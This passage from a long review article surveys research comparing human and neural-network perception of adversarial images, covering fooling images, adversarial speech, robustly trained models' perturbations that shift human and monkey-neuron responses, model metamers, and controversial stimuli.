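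Firestone replied that a deliberate search for hard images will find some, and that Zhou and Firestone had predicted such a mixture. The original 48 images were simply the ones that Nguyen and colleagues had printed in their paper. This is a fair point, because an experiment with hand-picked extremes can't measure how often fooling images are recognisable. But the experiment does show that agreement on one picture of a penguin doesn't mean people and the network have the same concept of a penguin.

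In the third experiment, the researchers compared patterned images with images that looked like static, and images made for ImageNet networks with images made for networks that read handwritten digits. Participants chose from ten labels, so guessing would give 10% agreement. They agreed with the ImageNet networks 26% of the time. Agreement on the digit images was 13.5% for patterns and 10.4% for static. A general preference for answering "0" or "1" may explain part of the 13.5%.

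*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier version of this work, shows that agreement depended heavily on the image, ranging from 5% to 59% across ten patterned ImageNet images. Participants rated their confidence far below the network's 99.6%.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers made new static images by starting from random pixels and using gradient descent until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. Participants saw three such images alongside real photographs of the class and had to find the image that contained the object. They did no better than guessing, and no image had agreement significantly above chance. Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper and accepted that people were at chance.

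The two sides still disagree about why. Zhou and Firestone argue that some patterns are too fine or too faint for human eyes, so failing to see them would be a limit on performance rather than competence. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm can produce both recognisable and unrecognisable images, and that networks also fail after simple changes to an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. Firestone accepts this reply for the patterned images but not for static. One direct test would be to blur or enlarge the static until its pattern was coarse enough to see, then check that the network was still fooled.

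The last experiment tested another possible explanation for low agreement. An image that fools only one network may do so because of a quirk in that network, which people would have no reason to share. Dujmović and colleagues therefore selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks put in the same class. Any two of the networks agreed on more than 90% of these images. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when given random labels, but less often than the 25% expected from guessing when given competing labels.

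The researchers chose those competing labels by first asking 20 other people what each image looked like. This makes low agreement with the networks likely, because the list contained labels close to what people would say unprompted. It also makes the task more like free naming, where people say whatever comes to mind. The participants agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they weren't just guessing. They saw something in common in these images, usually something other than what the networks' labels described.

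### What both sides can accept

The data in these papers conflict less than the titles suggest. On average, people choose the same label as the network more often than chance for the images that Zhou and Firestone tested, so those images aren't all meaningless to people. Agreement is modest when there are many labels to choose from, varies greatly from image to image, and shrinks when the alternative labels are well chosen. Some images that fool a network have no detectable meaning for people.

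The two teams still dispute what people rely on when they agree with the network. In the review, Firestone says that both teams think participants make educated guesses from features such as colour. Dujmović and colleagues reply that Zhou and Firestone argued the opposite when they concluded from the "pretzel" experiment that people notice deeper features. The results with competing labels favour the explanation based on simple features for most of the pictures, but not all. The "baseball" image, for example, has crossed red lines that resemble a ball's stitching, a more specific cue than colour.

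Zhou and Firestone also point out that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express this difference. Its answer "bagel" for a golden blob may therefore be closer to "it looks a bit like a bagel" than to "that is a bagel". This could explain the strange label, but not why the network gives one label 99% confidence when people see several that fit about equally well.

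### Hearing words in noise

An experiment that only asks people to describe what they perceive can miss knowledge they have. Lepori and Firestone (2022) demonstrated this in *Can You Hear Me Now?* with adversarial speech, sounds that a speech recogniser transcribes as a sentence but people reportedly hear as noise. Carlini and colleagues developed the method for making these sounds in 2016. Their program splits a sentence into its speech sounds, uses the recogniser's internal settings to calculate which acoustic measurements would best indicate each one, and searches for audio that produces those measurements. It also keeps each speech sound as short as possible, which distorts the audio further.

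When Lepori and Firestone asked people to write down what they heard, people transcribed 0.6% of these clips correctly after one hearing. Another group could replay the clips as often as they liked and got none right. Both groups transcribed at least 97% of ordinary computer-generated speech correctly. But in five other experiments, with 100 new participants each, people had only to choose between two answers:

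| Task | Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech or a backwards clip | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Do the same after one hearing, seeing the options only afterwards | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

The first two results don't show that anyone understood a word. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and playing them backwards reverses this, so people could notice the difference without hearing any speech. The phrases require people to catch at least one telling word, for example to choose between "milk" and "medicine" after "it is no use crying over spilled". One word can be enough, though, just as one colour can be enough to choose between "volcano" and "penguin". The 69.8% may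 also be a little high, because it covers only the trials on which people chose not to replay the clip, and those clips may have been clearer.

The sums were a stricter test, since all the possible answers were digits and no familiar phrase could help. If people either solved each sum or guessed, their score of 64.6% means they solved about 29% of the sums. This shows that people understood a good part of the message, but not necessarily all of it. Lepori and Firestone argue that success required hearing nearly every word, because people still got 67.8% right on trials where hearing only "plus" or "minus" would have favoured the wrong answer. But a listener who caught "six" and "two" and missed "minus" could still reject a wrong answer such as 7, because neither operation gives it.

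These experiments support the use of forced choices, but they don't settle the dispute over images. Each clip was built from the speech sounds of a real sentence, so a listener who hears "six minus two" has understood the message rather than made the machine's mistake. A fooling image contains no such message, and the network's label is only one of many things the image might resemble. The speech recogniser also used older statistical methods rather than a neural network, so the overlap isn't evidence about neural networks in particular.

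Lepori and Firestone note that sensitive tests can reveal differences as well as similarities. If people who saw the "baseball" image consistently preferred another label, such as "chainlink fence", that would be stronger evidence of a difference than their failure to say "baseball" unprompted. Dujmović and colleagues found something close to this with their transferable images, for which people chose the competing labels more often than chance.

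### Predicting a mistake without making it

People can also predict a machine's mistake without being tempted to make it. In the digit experiment, participants knew that the machine had misread each digit and had to choose an answer other than the digit they saw. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* argues that success on such a task would show that people can infer what misled the machine, not that they process the image as the machine does. Similarly, in the photographs with a noisy patch, the patch sometimes looks like a tiny version of the object that the network names. A person can, for example, find the milk can in the corner and still see that the photograph shows a train.

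The distinction matters most for natural failures, the unaltered photographs that machines get wrong. In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) ran five experiments on whether ordinary people can predict when and how machines will misclassify such pictures. Predicting when is easier in principle, because an odd angle or a cluttered background makes a picture harder for any observer, and people can notice this without knowing what features the machine uses. Predicting the wrong label is harder, because a person who foresees that a network will label a swimming alligator as a cliff must have noticed something cliff-like in the picture, perhaps its rough grey surface. That person evidently sees the feature but gives it too little weight to mistake the alligator for a cliff.

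## Why do perturbations from robustly trained models change what people see?

Perturbations made with ordinary networks sway people slightly at best, but those made with robust models, which have usually been trained on adversarial examples, can change people's answers completely. The first hint of this difference came from pictures of the networks' gradients, before anyone had tested it on people.

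### Gradients that people can read

The gradient that an attack follows has one slope for every number in the picture, so researchers can display it as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did this for ordinary and robust networks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that matter to people.

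The researchers then followed the gradients much further than an attack normally goes, up to an L2 distance of 40 from the original photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The results looked like noisy versions of the original when they used an ordinary network, but often looked like examples of another class when they used a robust network, even though that network had trained against L2 changes of only 1. These are the researchers' own descriptions of sample pictures, not measurements of what other people saw.

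Tsipras and colleagues attribute the difference to the features that adversarial training removes. People ignore tiny perturbations, and a network that learns to ignore them too has to stop relying on any feature that such perturbations can reverse. They illustrate this with one strong feature, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each of which favours the correct class by 0.03 on average but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. One alone is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the correct class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, making it wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it.

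Ordinary training therefore spreads a model's weights over the weak features, while adversarial training concentrates them on the strong one. If the model is a simple weighted sum, its gradient is the list of weights, so the gradient would look like static in the ordinary model and show one clear feature in the robust one.

This explains why the noise disappears, but not why what remains looks like part of an animal. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a reason. Almost every possible combination of pixel values looks like static, and realistic images occupy only a thin region among them, called the image manifold. A small change can stay on the manifold, as when a dog's ear gets a little longer, or leave it, as when faint static covers the dog. One way to make a network robust is to add a penalty on the size of its gradient $g$.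 The parts of the gradient along the manifold and away from it are at right angles, so the penalty splits in two:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \|g\|^2 = \text{loss} + \lambda \|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda \|g_{\text{off}}\|^2 .$$

If training shrinks $g_{\text{on}}$ too far, the network can no longer distinguish dogs from cats. Shrinking $g_{\text{off}}$ doesn't reduce accuracy on the training photographs, because they all lie on the manifold. Training should therefore remove mostly the off-manifold part, leaving a gradient that points towards other realistic images.

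Srinivas and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, the networks first became less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most realistic at an intermediate level of robustness. They judged realism with a similarity score known to match human perception well, so this experiment didn't test people directly either. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

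An earlier paper, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness* (2019), had also argued that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the manifold. The link also seems to work in reverse. Srinivas and colleagues report that *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) showed that training a network to have meaningful gradients can make it more robust.

The manifold can't be the full explanation, though. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, faint patterns predicted the classes of real photographs, so at least some of those patterns must lie on the manifold. Tsipras and colleagues' argument explains why robust networks drop them anyway.

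### Nine animals in a fifth of a second

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether pictures altered using these gradients also change people's answers. They used four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in adversarial training. One had none, and the other three were trained against L2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 and 10, respectively. They used each version to alter photographs of dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. Some attacks were untargeted. Others targeted a specific animal, so a photograph of a dog had eight altered versions, one for each of the other animals.

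The 119 participants did the experiment online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen, then nine buttons, and had no time limit for answering. Some trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle instead. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

The guide trained at a budget of 3 had the strongest effect. When it altered photographs by up to 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed for a specific answer, people chose that answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the nine buttons would give 11%, and someone who still clearly saw a dog would choose "frog" less often than that.

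Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal didn't work either. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a blend within a budget of 30 can contain only about 23% of the second photograph. People's answers also withstand random changes of up to about 30, which is why the researchers focused on budgets below that.

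The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste doesn't explain the result. The result also doesn't depend on the original set of photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when pictures of the same animals came from a different source, and 55% when the starting pictures were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Starting from random noise gave 70%, although the pictures were often unconvincing for some of the animals. The researchers also targeted two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, and many of the resulting pictures contained recognisable features of both.

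More adversarial training didn't always strengthen the effect. The guide trained at 1 influenced people much less than the one trained at 3. The guide trained at 10 was slightly less efficient than the one trained at 3, needing a budget of about 11 rather than about 9 to get people to choose the target 10% of the time. This fits the finding of Srinivas and colleagues that gradients are most realistic at an intermediate level of robustness.

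People were still more stable than the networks. For a fair comparison, the researchers needed a network that, like the participants, had played no part in making the pictures, so they used one with the same design and training as the guide but different random starting weights. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as they changed this network's. However, because this network is so similar to the guide, perturbations should transfer to it unusually well, which may account for part of the twofold difference.

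### Putting the budgets on one scale

Gaziv and colleagues limited the L2 size of the whole perturbation, whereas Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value. If no value in a picture with $n$ values changes by more than $\epsilon$, then

$$\|d\|_2 \le \epsilon \sqrt{n} .$$

A 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. A limit of 2 on the 0–255 scale, or 2/255 on the 0–1 scale, allows an L2 change of at most 3.0, and a limit of 16/255 allows at most 24.3. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, make the same conversion for the 32/255 limit that Elsayed and colleagues used and get 48.7. A larger picture would have a higher L2 limit for the same change per value, so the table assumes this size throughout.

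| Task | Networks that guided the attack | Original budget | L2 limit | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two copies | Ordinary | 2/255 per value | 3 | 52% of choices follow the perturbation |
| Classify a single picture | Ordinary | 16/255 per value | 24 | Few mistakes |
| Choose between two classes after a brief flash | Ordinary | 32/255 per value | 49 | Errors rise by 4 to 9 points |
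| Choose among nine animals | Ordinary | L2 of 30 | 30 | Almost none |
| Choose among nine animals | Robust | L2 of 30 | 30 | About 90% of answers leave the original animal |

The brief-flash experiment allowed larger perturbations, so size alone can't explain why the robust network's perturbations work so well. How the guide network was trained also seems to matter more than the type of budget. An L2 budget does let an attacker concentrate the change. With a budget of 30, an attacker could shift every value in a patch of 69 by 69 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, by a quarter of the full range, while a limit of 16/255 per value allows a shift of only about a sixteenth of the range anywhere. But when Gaziv and colleagues limited the change per value instead, the pictures looked about equally convincing to them.

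A budget of 30 is nonetheless large. Gaziv and colleagues note that studies of adversarial attacks typically use L2 budgets of 3 or less.

### A shared weakness or a new picture?

When people call a perturbed image of a dog a frog, they may share the network's weakness and be misled by a change that should be irrelevant. Or the perturbation may have added enough of a frog to the image that "frog" is now a correct answer.

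An L2 budget of 30 is sometimes enough to replace the object in a photograph. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using an L2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, using a change of 22. Someone who then answers "pineapple" or "strawberry" is right. Guo and colleagues conclude that, with an L2 budget above 20, anyone can change people's answers by pasting in an object, without using a model. The pineapple and strawberry may have been unusually easy examples, since blending in another animal failed at a budget of 30, but they show that staying within such a budget doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct.

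Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of handwritten test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They then edited digits by hand within that limit, and in 88% of cases most people saw a different digit. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the edited digits. If the researchers had kept the original labels, they would have counted the network's answers as correct and the people's as mistakes.

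Several results from the nine-animal task suggest that the perturbations draw the target animal into the picture. People agreed on a specific target, longer viewing didn't restore the original answer, and pictures aimed at two animals contained parts of both. But some people already chose the target at a budget of about 9, which allows much less drawing. At that budget, the patch that an attacker could shift by a quarter of the range shrinks from 69 by 69 pixels to about 21 by 21.

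Responses on the nine buttons can't establish what people saw, because nobody could answer "a dog with strange markings" or "half dog, half frog". Finding out would require giving people unlimited viewing time and letting them answer in their own words.

Even if people's new answers are correct, the experiment is evidence of shared features, because the search that made the pictures followed only the robust network's gradients. The same search on an ordinary network of the same design, with the same budget, produced changes that had almost no effect on what people saw. The robust network's features for "frog" must therefore overlap with those people use much more than the ordinary network's do. People still aren't as fragile as the robust network. At some perturbation strengths it changes its answer and people don't, so it still makes model-only mistakes.

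*L-WISE* (2024) found that a robust network's score for the correct class strongly predicts how often people misclassify a picture. Perturbations that raise this score can make pictures easier for people to recognise. They would be unlikely to help people if they only exploited a weakness peculiar to the network.

### Fooling visual neurons

Recordings from monkeys show how perturbations affect the visual system before an animal or person gives an answer. Most of these experiments recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that processes the appearance of objects. These neurons respond to complex features, and some respond mainly to faces.

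In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tried to alter pictures so that human faces looked like monkey faces, monkey faces like human faces, and noise like a human face. The changes had a mean squared error of 200 to 800 on the 0–255 scale, or an L2 size of about 21 to 43 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and trained a simple classifier to tell from the responses which kind of face the monkey was looking at. They also asked people to classify the pictures, giving them ample time.

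Attacks designed using a group of 14 ordinary networks barely affected the neurons or people. The researchers had more success after fitting a network to the responses of 22 monkey neurons. At the highest perturbation limit, this network's perturbations made people classify 64% of altered human faces as monkey faces, compared with 19% for the classifier based on the neurons' responses. For the other two changes, simply blending the picture towards a real human face, which clearly adds parts of the target, worked best on people, with success rates of 77% and 94%.

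Yuan and colleagues report that ordinary networks changed their answers at thresholds more than 100 times lower than those of people and monkeys, measured in mean squared error. This is a more than tenfold gap in L2 size, because mean squared error grows with the square of L2 size. Gaziv and colleagues found only a twofold gap between people and robust networks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues attacked the networks directly, while Gaziv and colleagues tested a network that hadn't guided the attack. Still, the difference suggests that adversarial training closes much of the gap.

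Guo and colleagues looked at smaller changes, mostly with L2 sizes of 1 to 10. They fitted a robust network to 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, used it to design a perturbation for each site, and refitted it with the new responses over six days. They measured how much each site's response changed, relative to its normal variation across photographs. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The sites' true sensitivity may be higher than measured, because the researchers designed the perturbations using an imperfect model of them.

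Even a budget of 1 affected the sites, although turning a single pixel from black to white takes 1.73. When people were asked whether a clean picture and one perturbed at this budget were identical, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. At an average budget of 4, the perturbations made sites respond to pictures from their least preferred category as strongly as they normally did to pictures from their most preferred one. Budgets this small are hardly enough to draw a new object, so single neurons do seem to share some of the networks' fragility. People's perception seems more stable. Guo and colleagues suggest that it may be less stable than researchers assume, or that the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons.

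Researchers can also steer several sites at once. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues recorded responses from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to alter new photographs to try to raise the activity of one site, or a chosen combination, without affecting the rest. The next day, the altered photographs shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average. Four standard deviations cover about 95% of a site's normal range. The intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the side effects on single pictures.

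The network predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the researchers measured in the monkeys, so it is an imperfect model of their neurons. The researchers could barely see the perturbations, but they didn't test whether the altered photographs changed what the monkeys or people perceived. The paper suggests that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to nearly the same perception. If so, controlling these neurons would not be enough to control what someone sees.

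### Equal predictions, unequal control

A network that predicts neurons' responses well can't necessarily be used to control them. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to responses from face-selective areas in two monkeys. Both networks predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each network to make series of 11 versions of a photograph that should lower or raise a recording site's response in regular steps.

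In the first monkey, the responses followed the robust network's steps with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.47 for the ordinary network. In the second, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the ordinary one relied more on textures like hair and fur. The researchers also made controversial stimuli, for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the actual responses. The detailed results cover only five sites per monkey, chosen for their reliability, and one network design.

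*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict responses well but be poor at changing them. A fitted model is a weighted sum of image features. For prediction, the weights only have to be accurate for features that vary between photographs. But to change a response, a researcher alters the picture in the direction of the weights, so an error in any weight affects the result.

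Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A second, very fine feature has a standard deviation of 0.01. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but the fitted model's weights are 1 and 3. On photographs, the mistaken weight typically changes the prediction by only 0.03, which is easy to miss. But altering a picture in the direction of the model's weights changes the fine feature three times as much as the coarse one. If the total change has size 1, the model predicts that the response will rise by 3.2, but it rises by only 0.32.

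The theory fits a wider evaluation that Wang and colleagues describe, in which models that failed to control neurons tended to add fine detail that had little effect. Some of these models could still predict which pictures made by other models would work, presumably because those pictures contained little of the fine detail that the failed models weighted wrongly.

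## Do robustly trained models group images as people do?

A robust model's perturbations can make people see a frog where there was a dog, but they change the original photograph only by a limited amount. The model might still give the label "frog" to images that are very different from any photograph and that no person would call frogs. Researchers look for such disagreements in two ways. They make images that one model can't distinguish from a photograph and check whether people still recognise them, or they make images on which two models confidently disagree and check which model people agree with.

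### Different images, same internal response

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they trigger the same response in the eye. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created "model metamers", each an image that produces nearly the same internal response in a neural network as another image does.

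To make one, the researchers chose a photograph $x$ and a layer of the network, and recorded the layer's activations $a(x)$. They then took an image of random pixels, $x'$, and changed it by gradient descent until its activations matched:

$$\min_{x'} \; \| a(x') - a(x) \| .$$

Every later layer depends on the matched layer's output, so it also responds to both images in nearly the same way, and the network gives them the same label. Earlier layers can respond differently. For example, if a layer passes on only the sum of two numbers, it gives 8 for both 3 and 5 and 8 and 0, and no later layer can recover the original pair. The network is invariant to the difference between the pairs, meaning its response is the same for both.

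Any system that recognises objects needs some invariances, because a dog is still a dog in a different light or pose. The metamer test checks whether a network also ignores differences that matter to people. If it ignored only what people ignore when they name objects, people would recognise every metamer of a dog photograph as a dog, though they might still notice that it differs from the photograph, because human vision does much more than name objects.

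Adversarial examples show that a network is too sensitive to some changes, and metamers can show that it isn't sensitive enough to others. Adversarial training directly reduces the first problem, but it isn't obvious that it should also reduce the second.

In each visual experiment, about 20 people saw an image followed by a noise pattern, then clicked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues tested ten networks that had not been adversarially trained, five of them trained on especially large datasets. People recognised metamers less often when they were made from later layers, and did little better than chance on those from the last layers. The networks recognised the same images as well as they recognised the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like static, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern.

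Feather and colleagues also ruled out some likely explanations. Metamers were just as hard to recognise when the networks had learned without labels, so human-assigned classes weren't the cause. Training on stylised pictures, which makes a network rely less on texture, didn't make the metamers easier to recognise either. Two networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem. Their late-layer metamers sounded like noise, and people could rarely pick out the right word from 793 possibilities.

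### What adversarial training improves

Metamers from adversarially trained vision networks were easier for people to recognise in every comparison. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. But people still recognised late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks less often than photographs. The scores also overstate recognition, because people chose from 16 icons and could sometimes pick the right one for a badly distorted picture.

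Smoother images account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers penalised rough detail in the search for an ordinary AlexNet's metamers, the metamers became more recognisable, but still less so than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalty also partly defeats the purpose of the test, because the smoothness comes from the researchers rather than the network.

More robustness didn't reliably make metamers easier to recognise. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

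Two modified versions of AlexNet also show that robustness can't be the whole reason adversarial training helps. One smoothed its signals before shrinking them, which prevents aliasing, an error that turns fine patterns into false coarse ones. The other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and had noise added to its responses during training. The two were equally robust, yet people recognised the smoothing version's metamers much more often, mainly those from intermediate layers.

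### Why other models predict what people recognise

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Average recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people, both across 219 combinations of a vision network and a layer and across 144 combinations of a hearing network and a layer.

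They explain this by distinguishing the invariances that a task requires from those peculiar to one network. Every network that recognises dogs must ignore changes in lighting, and so must people. But each network also has blind spots that the task doesn't require. The search for a metamer starts from random pixels and doesn't correct what the network can't detect, so some randomness remains. A person or another network without the same blind spots detects this randomness, so both can fail to recognise the metamer even if they otherwise use very different features.

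Adversarial training seems to remove some of these blind spots. It made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. If it had replaced the old blind spots with new ones specific to that network, the metamers would have been no easier for other networks to recognise.

People may have individual blind spots too, but this is hard to test because nobody can record a person's neural responses in enough detail to make metamers by this method. If people do have such blind spots, unrecognisable metamers might be normal for any system that recognises things. Feather and colleagues argue against this, because changes in training and design greatly reduced the problem in networks. Their argument shows that a recognition system needn't have so many blind spots, but it doesn't show how many blind spots people have. *MAME* (2026) explores metamers using feedback from people's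 perception, which doesn't require recording their neural responses.

Passing the metamer test proves little by itself. A network that only copied its input couldn't recognise anything, but it would pass because its only metamer would be the original photograph.

### Keeping the label while the picture disappears

A metamer matches a whole layer's response. It is easier to preserve only the final label, and this can also produce images that people don't recognise. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack by requiring a minimum change to the image and keeping the label $y$:

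$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \epsilon \quad \text{while} \quad f(x') = y .$$

At each step, the program changes the image to make the correct label more probable. If the image is then too close to the original, the program pushes it back out to the minimum distance. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still gave the correct label with almost 100% confidence after L2 changes of 16, which is 32 times the usual limit for an ordinary attack.

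Borji mainly used the accuracy of a second network, which had played no part in the attack, as a proxy for whether people could recognise the images. Borji also ran a pilot with five people, who gave 260 judgements and could answer "cannot tell". The table compares both sets of results with those from a control in which random noise changed the image by the same amount.

| Minimum L2 change | Second network | Second network, random noise | People | People, random noise |
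|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

The pilot's 8% figure comes from only 12 judgements and has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 25%. Even so, the second network was a poor substitute for people. It still recognised about half the images at the largest change, when people recognised hardly any, and random noise disrupted it much more than it disrupted people. Using it as a proxy therefore probably underestimates the gap between people and the attacked network.

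People did about as badly with random noise of the largest size, so their failure at that size needs no special explanation. The attacked network's confidence is surprising, because the images have lost nearly everything people could use. These are fooling images that started as photographs, and the network's errors on them count as model-only mistakes for the same reason as with other fooling images.

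Like metamers, the altered images often depend on blind spots specific to one network. A second network gave the original label to about 97% of the altered handwritten digits, 36% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the images from ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10 images made with convolutional networks, a small vision transformer did worse than a second convolutional network. Borji had expected it to do better, because transformers tend to rely more on shape and the attack destroyed texture faster than edges.

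Adversarial training didn't stop the attack in Borji's comparison of defences. A network that kept 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks still gave every image its original label at the largest change. Borji measured how often networks kept the original label after a large change. Keeping it isn't necessarily a fault, because two photographs of the same dog can also differ greatly and should have the same label. Feather and colleagues instead measured whether people could recognise the resulting images, and found that adversarial training improved recognition.

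### Setting two models against each other

With ordinary adversarial examples, researchers usually have to assume that the correct label hasn't changed. They don't have to assume this with controversial stimuli, which two models classify differently, because at most one of the models can match people's answer.

For models $f_1$ and $f_2$ and classes A and B, the search minimises

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) \; - \; \log f_2(B \mid x) .$$

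If the first model gives A a probability of 90% and the second gives B 90%, each term is about 0.11 and the total is 0.21. If the first gives A 99% but the second gives B only 1%, the total is 4.6. The search therefore can't succeed unless both probabilities are high.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced the method in *Controversial stimuli*, using a slightly different score. Their models could report several objects in an image, or none, so a high probability for A didn't rule out B. The researchers therefore maximised the smallest of four numbers: the first model's probability for A, the second's for B, and one minus each model's probability for the other class. An image scored well only if each model detected its own class and rejected the other.

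They began with nine models that read handwritten digits. Starting from random pixels, they made images for every pair of models, such as one that the first model read as a 3 and the second as a 7. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. People could rate every digit zero.

Images that two ordinary classifiers labeled differently were usually meaningless to people, which counted against both models. One of these classifiers still detected digits in the meaningless images, even though its training had included pictures without digits. When one of the two models had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget, the images showed traces of digits, and people tended to see the digit that the robust model detected.

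A repeat of the experiment used seven CIFAR-10 models and 60 people. Two adversarially trained models predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary classifiers did. The best predictor in each experiment was a model that had also learned the distribution of the images. No model reached the noise ceiling.

The ranking also depended on the pictures. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet predicted people's ratings best. If the researchers had used only photographs, they would have missed the robust models' advantage.

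### Four robust models and 1,008 images

Robust models can be more like people than ordinary models are and still not group images into classes as people do. When researchers search pixel by pixel for images that two robust models classify differently, they often find images in which people recognise nothing. People then agree with neither model, but this only indirectly tests where the models separate, say, frogs from birds, because the models learned to tell classes apart, not to reject images without objects.

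Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among the pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, can produce. All the resulting images contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous. BigGAN makes each picture from 128 numbers, which determine its details, and a class setting, which the search could mix from the two target classes. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm tried 22 sets of numbers, scored the pictures with the formula above, and moved towards the better ones. This method needs only the models' probabilities, not their gradients.

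The four models were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The researchers used eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships, and made three images for every combination of two models and two target classes, 1,008 in all.

Each of the 60 participants judged 168 images. They chose between the two target classes without a time limit and rated their confidence. They didn't know that the options came from models that disagreed.

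| Predictor of a person's answer | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Those that targeted it | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Those that targeted it | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | Those that targeted it | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | Those that targeted it | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Those that targeted each model | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| The same four models | Those that targeted other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
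| 17 further robust models, on average | All | 67.3% |
| Another person, on average | All | 81.3% |

None of the four models did significantly better or worse than chance on the images that targeted it. People's uncertainty doesn't explain this, because even when all ten people gave the same answer, the models agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among the other participants matched theirs about 93% of the time.

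When the convolutional networks leaned strongly towards a class, people were a little more likely to lean the same way. On a measure that takes confidence into account, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking of answers by strength, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102. Both scores were reliably above zero, but the two transformers' scores were not.

### Could a human-like model have passed?

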